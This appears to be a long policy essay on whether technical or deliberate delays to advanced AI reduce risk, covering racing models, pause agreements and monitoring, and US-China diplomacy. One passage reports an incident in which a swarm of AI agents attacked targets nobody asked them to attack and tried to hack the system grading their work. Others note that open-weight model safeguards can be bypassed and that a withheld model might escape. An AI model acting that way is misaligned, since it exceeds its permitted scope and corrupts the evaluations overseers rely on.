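A pause on new models would not affect models that are already public. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and CAISI notes that anyone who runs one on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

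### Starving followers and guarding models

The follower equation supports the AI Futures Project's reply that American restraint would slow China too. In the constant-speed example, the follower advances 100 points in the year after the leader halts, instead of the 200 it would have gained if the leader had kept moving. After two years it has advanced 141 points instead of 400. The follower therefore reaches every level of capability later, but it still catches up with the leader and passes it. Someone who mainly fears that any country will build superintelligence soon can take comfort in the delay, but someone who mainly fears that China will build it first has to worry about China taking the lead.

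In November 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that this is delaying flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Chinese companies evidently depend on American inputs. But because the two restrictions came together, it is unclear how much of the delay is due to the defences against distillation, and Moonshot's estimate covers only the loss of computing.

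A leader that pauses development usually keeps selling its existing models, so followers could go on distilling the best of them until they had learned what they could. The pause denies followers only the leader's future models. To slow them sooner, the leader would also have to restrict who can use its current models.

If a rival can steal a model as soon as it exists, a six-month research lead is worth very little, and racing ahead just gives the rival better models to steal. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that the United States could have a larger lead at superhuman levels if it slowed capability research and rapidly improved security than if it raced.

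How much this helps depends on when the security is put in place. If the leader halves the rate of diffusion on the day it halts, Gan's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. In the constant-speed version, a leader that halves diffusion years earlier and keeps advancing eventually doubles its lead, and the catch-up time doubles to 24 months. Security work done before a pause therefore helps considerably more than the same work begun when the pause starts. The AI Futures Project's argument depends on the slowdown bringing about security that companies would otherwise have put off, because a pause without it uses up the lead and leaves the models as easy to steal as before.

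Laboratories stuck on a technical problem have as much time to improve their security as those withholding a model, but less reason to do so, because they have no dangerous model to protect. The idea that eventually solves the problem may also be harder to keep secret than a model's weights, since a researcher can pass it to a rival in conversation, while a thief has to copy the weights out of a data centre.

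## Racing, leads and agreements to wait

A developer with a rival close behind has less time for safety work and more reason to skip it. Whether this is a reason against a late arrival of advanced AI depends on how the delay affects leads, the number of competitors and the hostility between them.

### Why close competitors take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds advanced AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't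 care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, seε/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if µ is at least en.

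If all the teams know each other's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, and s − Δ is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without giving the second team a reason to take the risk.

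The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Probability of disaster | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about how far each has got. The effect of information is a problem for anyone who wants inspectors to reveal each side's progress. But an agreement might also make rivals less hostile. If two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's progress learn everything about it and halve their enmity, the risk falls from 50 to 42 percent.

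A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. At µ = 2, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's capability take every precaution. When µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The teams in this model choose once, can't make agreements and face no regulator, so the model is more useful for identifying which changes make a race more dangerous than for estimating how dangerous a race is.

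### When research is hard for everyone

The model does not include time, so applying it to a delay requires a further assumption. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by 12 months, its lead is six months, and enmity is at its maximum. Then Δ is 0.5 and the leader takes half of the precautions. If research becomes twice as hard for everyone and the follower relies on its own work, the same capability gap takes 12 months to close, and the leader can take all of the precautions. Technical difficulty would then make the race safer, provided the precautions have not become harder too. If the follower mostly copies the leader, it stays six months behind, as in the constant-speed example of diffusion, and the leader gains no extra time for precautions.

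How much laboratories gain by skipping safety tests probably also depends on the kind of difficulty they face. Skipping tests won't help them find a missing idea, but it saves time once somebody has the idea, or once a pause ends and everyone knows what to try next. The race is therefore likely to be most dangerous just after either kind of delay ends.

The longer advanced AI takes to build, the less we can infer from who leads today. In an online debate that began around 2019, one participant was reasonably confident that DeepMind would be first if anyone built advanced AI within a year, but expected the answer to be much less obvious in 15 years. Within seven years, OpenAI and Anthropic had also reached the frontier. A long technical delay may therefore turn a race between two developers into a race between five, and a careful developer may lose its lead before its care is needed.

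### Spending a lead early or late

A country that delays alone uses up its lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's September essay as accepting that, without China, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A company that delays alone probably has a smaller lead to use up, since the leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals.

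In *Slowing AI*, a post about the "crunch time" shortly before developers deploy critical models, Stein-Perlman argues that a leading laboratory that uses up its lead now cannot use it later. Time in that final period is usually more valuable, partly because researchers can study stronger models and partly because laboratories can apply safety methods to the model that matters. A delay should therefore preserve the lead where it can. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations slows only the leaders, while more expensive compute slows everyone about equally and less diffusion mainly slows the followers. Stein-Perlman thinks this trade-off between now and later applies to the lead but generally not to other ways of gaining time, because a policy that slows AI now makes similar policies more likely in future.

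A leader can regain much of the lead it loses during a halt if its own research is faster than the follower's. In the constant-speed version of the follower equation, a six-month halt shrinks the gap from 100 points to 31. If the halt continued, the follower could catch up in another six months. If the leader returns to full speed, the gap recovers to 69 points after six months and 86 after a year, when the follower would again need about 11 months to catch up with a halted leader. But if both do research at the same speed and neither copies, a leader that is six months ahead and halts for six months permanently loses its lead. Stein-Perlman's warning therefore applies best to leads that come only from starting earlier, and to delays that follow each other closely.

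The simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* suggest that a leader may be wrong to save its whole lead for the last months of takeoff. Two of the rules that Gan tests, a monthly ceiling on risk and a requirement to do research with older models, slow the leader mainly towards the end. The leader's own risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the ceiling and to 68 percent with older models. But the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, can then catch up while both have very capable models. The combined risk from the two countries rises from 80 percent in an open race to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent with older models.

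Other forms of one-sided delay do better. If the leader gives 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout takeoff, the combined risk is 41 percent. If it pauses for the first 12 months but continues its safety research, the risk is 29 percent. So the best time for a leader to wait may be near the start of takeoff, when its models are already useful for safety research but a follower that draws close is not yet very dangerous. These figures assume that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both, for instance by stopping the other's program.

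Defenders of one-sided restraint add that the rival might slow down too, because it has less reason to hurry or less to copy. The racing model does not support the first reason unless restraint also lowers enmity, since a smaller gap makes the follower more willing to take risks. The second reason is better founded. *America First* suggests that American laboratories could slow the frontier by themselves and keep their lead if foreign releases depend heavily on the public capabilities of American models. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release is derived from American models.

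Few people ask for a long one-sided pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most advocates of a pause want a mutual one. Pause AI, which the essay describes as the most extreme such organisation, primarily asks for a treaty that China would also sign. The essay estimates the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute.

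### An agreement with a clock

If both countries pause, the leader keeps its lead. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month shared pause leaves a combined risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But a leader that pauses alone for longer than that is overtaken, while a shared pause can continue, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7 percent. This again assumes that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both. If the follower goes on to complete its own takeoff, the risk after the same 24-month pause is 79 percent, so the case for a long shared pause depends heavily on whether the follower does so.

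Each side also has to worry that the other is advancing in secret. Gan treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs chosen for illustration. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the outcome at another 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

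- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If one advances and the other never responds, the one that advances gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then also about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2).

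Inspectors need a 32 percent chance of detecting the cheating follower before it catches up. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors can take 31 months on average to discover a violation. If it needs six, they have to work twice as fast, which costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing rather than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs that much when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up.

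As compute grows during the pause, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years. Once it falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement. By month 24, adequate monitoring would cost each of them 1.8, although neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

The date moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions one at a time:

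| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
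| The follower's own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's pace, not 13 | Month 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. In the simulations, it cuts the risk of a 36-month shared pause by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the assumed 10 percent risk, which raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. When monitoring costs half as much, the assumed 36-month pause instead sets the limit at 31.8 months, because by then too little of the pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the scheduled restart.

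Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. It looks even less likely to last that long if China is closer behind the United States than Gan's follower is behind the leader. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that cooperation with a country that has a tenth of the leader's compute would last about six months.

These dates are only as reliable as the payoffs, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. The game also assumes lower risks than the takeoff scenario it accompanies. With the scenario's risks, of 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a three-year shared pause, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can last only from then until month 10.4. The game treats being overtaken as a lasting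 defeat, although in Gan's simulation an overtaken leader still finishes takeoff first.

Deterrence is also a low standard, because a country that cheats despite the monitoring would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut this to 10 percent from the start, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

The conclusion that catch-up time shrinks during a pause is more robust than any of the dates. Catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing. If an agreement also stopped the growth of both countries' compute, a secret program would need as long to catch up in month 24 as on the first day. People worry that accumulated chips would allow a sudden restart, but the accumulation also undermines the agreement long before any restart by shortening the time a secret program needs to catch up.

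### Why a technical obstacle has no clock

When laboratories are stuck on a technical problem, they have no agreement to wait that a rival could break. Each already assumes the others are trying as hard as they can, so nobody needs inspectors to verify that a competitor is holding back. If progress depends on a missing idea, a secret program with ten times the chips may get no further than an open one, though more compute may help a follower reach the frontier sooner.

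During a technical delay, one laboratory may find the missing idea and tell nobody, leaving its rivals with no monitoring system to warn them and no known method with which to respond. This could happen in any month, and growing stocks of chips could make it more dangerous. But a technical delay avoids one weakness of a shared pause, which can collapse because both sides foresee when monitoring will no longer be worthwhile. The date of a discovery can't be foreseen.

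### Does coordination get easier with time?

People who think that short timelines may be safer argue that extra years mostly give more competitors time to enter the race. As chips get cheaper, more groups can afford to try, and more of them would have to sign any agreement to wait. If advanced AI comes soon, Chinese companies are less likely to be in the lead, so American companies are under less pressure to rush. They expect governments to get better at regulating AI over time, but not by enough to offset the added competition.

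Critics reply that this depends on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive. They argue that who will lead in 30 years is very uncertain, so moving the arrival date closer could greatly change China's chances, but that it matters much less if advanced AI is only ten years away. They also expect slower progress to produce more warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but not catastrophic. They think a month gained just before AI becomes dangerous is worth more than one gained years earlier.

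At the time of this debate, participants thought American companies were several years ahead of China. The lead now seems to be less than one year. China is already a competitor, which weakens the argument for hurrying that a two-year delay would make it one. But the smaller lead makes a one-sided delay riskier.

The 2019 debate already included an exception to the argument about cheap chips. If someone could run an advanced AI on $10,000 of rented computing and lacked only the method, cheaper chips would add few competitors. This exception applies when AI is delayed because an idea is missing, but not when developers deliberately pause.

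Participants hoped that the danger would become uncontroversial, that governments would get better at watching would-be developers, and that companies would get better at guarding their work. Surveillance and security could improve whether the delay was technical or deliberate, though people would also get better at evading them.

Opinion has changed, but not mainly because time passed. Amodei was persuaded by what recent models had done. If AI had been stuck at its 2023 level for those years, people would have had more time to discuss the danger but none of this evidence. One participant in the earlier debate worried that during such a slump people might conclude that safety had never been important. Time probably helps coordination most when models keep improving and people can see what goes wrong, as they can under pacing. A pause late in development would at least leave people with alarming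 models to study.

Recognising the danger is not enough to bring about a pause either. AI Impacts once asked what prevents a mutual pause when Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say that AI poses a huge risk. It thought they could probably get the cooperation of the other people they need, including China's leader. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, and President Trump refused. So the obstacle was partly that company heads cannot commit their countries.

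John Strand, a security consultant interviewed by TechRadar, thinks slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. Similarly, in Gan's game, racing remains a stable outcome even with adequate monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing.

### The dispute over pacing and China

In his September essay, Amodei asks for both China's cooperation and measures to hold China back. He writes that global pacing requires cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. In November, he again proposed coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

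Beijing responded mainly to the proposed restrictions. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The same article reports that Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework and that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI's security risks soon, so Beijing was not rejecting all cooperation. On the American side, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

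Anthropic argues, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country may have the best model while the other has put AI into more factories, and a small advantage on a benchmark doesn't win a war. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which says Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to a decisive success.

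In Gan's model, export controls can both help and harm an agreement. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But if the controls also make the leader more likely to win a race, the follower gains less by cooperating. If the expected American share of control were 60 percent instead of 50, cooperation would end in month 2.9. So Amodei's combination of chip controls and negotiation could work, but controls that make China expect to lose may leave it with too little reason to sign.

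China's opinion of the danger may matter even more. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China needs to be properly scared of AI too. Gan's payoffs support this. Suppose one country thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent whatever anybody does. It then gains only 0.6 from pausing, which is what it saves on development, while an unanswered breakout is worth 3.7. It would comply only if a violation took more than four years to succeed, but the follower needs at most one year to succeed. No agreement is possible on those terms, however frightened the other country is.

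The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on much less than a pause. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi urged that AI remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the US had tightened its chip restrictions just before the talks.

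A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remain open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and analysts expect the new restrictions to test the détente (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). An incident channel could give two governments some practice in telling each other about failures, but neither would learn from it whether the other is training a more capable model.

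## What the extra time is worth

What people can do with an extra year depends on which AI models exist during it. If advanced AI is late because it is hard to build, most of the extra years come before there are any dangerous models. People can use those years to work on theory, build institutions and train researchers. A deliberate delay can come later, when there are capable models to study. Technical difficulty could also stall research after capable models exist, but nobody can choose at what point it stalls.

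### Before and after capable models exist

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because safety researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study them with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people used it for alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). It would also give the public more time to decide how to use AI.

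The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. A swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Researchers could not have observed this behavior in the models of 2023. But if people apply the argument at every stage, they will never pause, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. At some point the danger of building a better model outweighs what researchers could learn from it.

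*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies a similar idea. Bostrom divides the wait into the years before developers have a deployable system and a pause before they deploy it. He expects a "safety windfall" early in the pause, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In several of his scenarios, safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk per year before the system exists. During the pause, it removes remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that.

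Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. At these rates, one more year before the system exists lowers it to 47.5 percent. A one-year pause once the system exists lowers it from 50 percent to about 28 percent, a second year to 25 percent and a third to 24 percent. The first year of the pause removes as much risk as eleven extra years before the system exists. This comparison depends on the rates, which Bostrom chose as illustrations. If early safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, which he assumes in other scenarios, the first year of the pause removes only as much risk as about five extra years.

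The opposing view is that early time also matters because some work cannot be hurried. Suppose a theory of safe AI requires six results, each building on the last, and each takes eight months however many teams work on it. The work then takes four years. A five-year delay caused by technical difficulty leaves time for all six results, while a one-year pause leaves time for only one. Gan makes a similar but milder assumption, that safety research with twenty times its usual compute goes only 2.7 times as fast.

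This argument is weaker where capable models can do the research themselves. If AI cuts the time needed for each of the six results from eight months to two, they all fit into a one-year pause. But AI does much less to speed up passing laws, hiring inspectors or building trust between rival governments, and a pause late in development needs those inspectors on its first day. The best argument for extra time early in development is therefore that it prepares people to use a later pause well.

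Developers can adjust a deliberate delay in response to what researchers find, but a technical delay ends when somebody solves the problem, whatever safety tests show. Bostrom simulates safety tests whose results determine when developers deploy. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at deployment from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

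### Risk per month and risk per advance

Extra time can also raise the total risk, because some dangers add to it every month they last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider a world with only state hazard, the risk that comes from being at a given level of technology. In that world, halving the speed of progress doubles the total hazard. If progress stops for good at a level with any hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year amounts to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

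Short delays have a modest effect. In their numerical example, the hazard is currently 0.1 percent a year and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points.

When the risk comes from each advance rather than from each year, the effect of a temporary delay depends on ζ, the exponent that measures how strongly danger rises with speed. A permanent stop, by contrast, avoids the risk of later advances because nobody makes them.

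These results assume that safety improves as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example where safety measures improve every year regardless of what happens to technology. The hazard is A(1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and t is time. In this example, slower technology is always safer. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with k below 1, the total hazard is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and the chance of survival is 14 percent. With k = 0.8 the total is 5, and the chance is below 1 percent, while with k at or above 1 nobody survives.

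Amodei and those who value time gained before capable models exist disagree largely about how extra time protects people. Any delay helps, whatever its cause, if protection depends mainly on having more years, as it does when theories have to be worked out in sequence. But if protection comes mainly from studying capable models, a delay before they exist achieves little and leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer.

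Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect faster growth to bring safety sooner, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for it. But their main results concern speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas a pause on AI would let vaccines and disease monitoring keep advancing. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Their paper is a much better argument against stopping technology forever than against a two-year pause in one field.

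### If safety research works

In Gan's model, the value of extra time depends heavily on how productive safety research is. This research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). At Gan's reference productivity, a laboratory that uses its usual 5 percent of compute for safety removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month.

The table compares a laboratory that learns nothing with one that learns at the reference rate. The 20 and 2 percent figures are Gan's results, and the other figures for late arrival are calculated from the paper's equations. Hazards are set so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk in both columns.

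| | Takeoff ends | Risk if nothing is learned | Risk at reference productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 18 | 75% | 75% |
| Every step 1.55 times harder | Month 23 | 78% | 63% |
| One-year pause, usual safety research | Month 23 | 70% | 52% |
| One-year pause, freed compute goes to safety | Month 23 | 70% | 20% |
| One year of safety research only, then the full-speed path | Month 30 | 76% | 2% |

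When research is harder, safety researchers have five more months, which lowers the risk from 75 to 63 percent. A pause that ends takeoff on the same date lowers the risk more, partly because the laboratory learns before most of the danger arises. The risk falls much further if the laboratory gives the compute freed by the pause to safety research. It can't do this when research is merely harder, because it is still using half its compute to advance capability.

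Some forms of pacing are much worse bets. If safety research yields nothing, minimum shares of compute raise the risk by 5.4 points, and research with older models raises it by 16.8. When Gan varies how safety research works across ten versions of the model, minimum shares lower the risk by 15 to 71 points. The effect of research with older models ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

Under the plan in the last row of the table, the laboratory stops advancing for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late. Because its compute quadruples during the pause, following that path takes only 12.5 percent of its compute, and the rest continues to go to safety.

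Even if productivity is only 0.69 of the reference value, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk, against 75 percent in the full-speed benchmark. At that productivity, ordinary safety research removes about 5.8 percent of later hazard a month. The plan needs at least that productivity to keep the hazard below Gan's ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If productivity is below 0.57 of the reference value, no plan that delays each advance by at most a year can stay under that ceiling.

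Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is that low only because full service resumes after takeoff. For the 30 months before then, customers get no service, and few companies could survive that without public money. If productivity is at least the reference value, a plan with 7.5 months of safety research reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent, though customers still lose about half of the services in the first two years. This plan leaves an 8 percent risk.

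Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan derives the reference value from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and works backwards to the monthly rate.

The rate also cannot hold for long before takeoff. Five years of research at 8.3 percent a month would cut the hazard by a factor of about 175 and the risk from 75 percent to below 1 percent. Anyone who applies that rate to earlier years should think that a five-year delay caused by technical difficulty would nearly solve the problem. Anyone who finds that absurd has to assume, as Amodei does, that safety research achieves much less before capable models exist, or that much of its work stops being useful as models change.

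### When to pause during takeoff

Bostrom expects time to be most valuable just before deployment, but in Gan's scenario a month of pausing is worth most at the start of takeoff. A month of ordinary safety research at that point removes 0.117 from the total hazard. The value of a month's pause falls as takeoff continues and becomes negative after month 15.9, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce.

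The case for a later pause is stronger if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if knowledge from early models does not apply to later ones. Gan tests both for a one-year pause in which freed compute goes to safety. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start of takeoff. If half of the knowledge is lost during takeoff, the best time is month 2.1. The best time moves well into takeoff, to month 9.2, only when both are true. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27 percent risk, against 30 percent for a pause at the start.

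So a government that pauses too early loses little in these cases, while one that waits until the last two or three months may make things worse. "Early" here means after AI has taken over all software engineering, so this does not support a pause in 2023. Bostrom reaches a different answer partly because, in his basic model, the risk from AI comes at deployment, and a finished system that developers hold back poses no danger of its own. In Gan's model, such a system might escape.

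### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks AI development is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, whereas its critics sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A heart patient who refuses an operation is still in danger, and one who postpones it may get a better surgeon but may also die waiting. He argues that people are in a similar position because about 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

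His analysis is *person-affecting*, meaning it counts only the interests of people who exist now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them more expected years of life as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

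When people can also wait, the best moment to launch in his basic model is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and g is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With the lifespans above, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people should launch when the risk falls to 18.6 percent. The wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

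Once the safety windfall is included, Bostrom's advice is that developers should move quickly to a system they could deploy and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The table gives the best length of that pause when early safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year.

| Risk today | System available now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
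|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The longer technical difficulty has already delayed AI, the less there is to gain from a deliberate pause. Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could remove the technical delay. If the initial risk is 50 percent and the system is 20 years away, the best plan in his model is to skip the 20 years and pause for 1.3 years. By his rates, the risk at launch would be about 26 percent, whereas waiting out the 20 years and pausing for 11 months would lower it to about 10 percent. The riskier plan still scores better in his model because many people alive today would die during those 20 years.

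The person-affecting assumption matters most here. Someone who also cares about future generations will worry less about deaths during the wait and more about whether humanity survives. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction and that a successful launch ends them. People would then maximise humanity's chance of survival by launching when AI risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent. If that risk starts at 20 percent and safety progresses at the same rate as before, this means waiting 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves this perspective for later work and that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

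The model also overstates the harm of short delays to people alive today. A constant death rate of 1/40 means 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, about 0.8 percent of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of those years. With the actual death rate in the formula, the best wait in the eight-month example becomes roughly a decade, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

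Another objection is that developers who hurry may be unable to pause at the end. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are now only months apart, and a pause of 1.3 years is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time. If developers launch without pausing, the risk is 50 percent if they skipped the 20 years and 18 percent if they took them, so the case for hurrying depends on how likely a pause is.

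The old and the sick would benefit most from an early launch, while healthy young people have time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier date, since they have less to lose and are less likely to survive a long wait. One objection is that people over seventy have already had a full life, but he thinks it would no longer hold if AI could restore their health. Even so, an early launch would expose everyone to a risk that many would refuse, which is one reason to take seriously Amodei's demand that society have a say.

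### What waiting costs

People go without the benefits of advanced AI during either kind of delay. If it would eventually prevent half of all deaths, each month of delay means about 2.6 million more deaths. A one-month delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

Other dangers accumulate in both cases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to natural disasters and to risks from other technologies, which a superintelligence might have prevented. Weaker AI adds to these risks if it helps people make biological weapons or makes war more likely. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause to represent such dangers, the best pause falls from 2.2 to 1.3 years in the case of an 80 percent risk and a system five years away.

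These losses count against a deliberate delay because governments could avoid them by not imposing it. A delay caused by technical difficulty may lead to just as many deaths, but voters can't prevent those, except perhaps by choosing to fund more research. A deliberate delay can also recover some of the lost benefits if laboratories give their research compute to customers during the pause. People would then get more use out of existing models, though they would wait longer for better ones.

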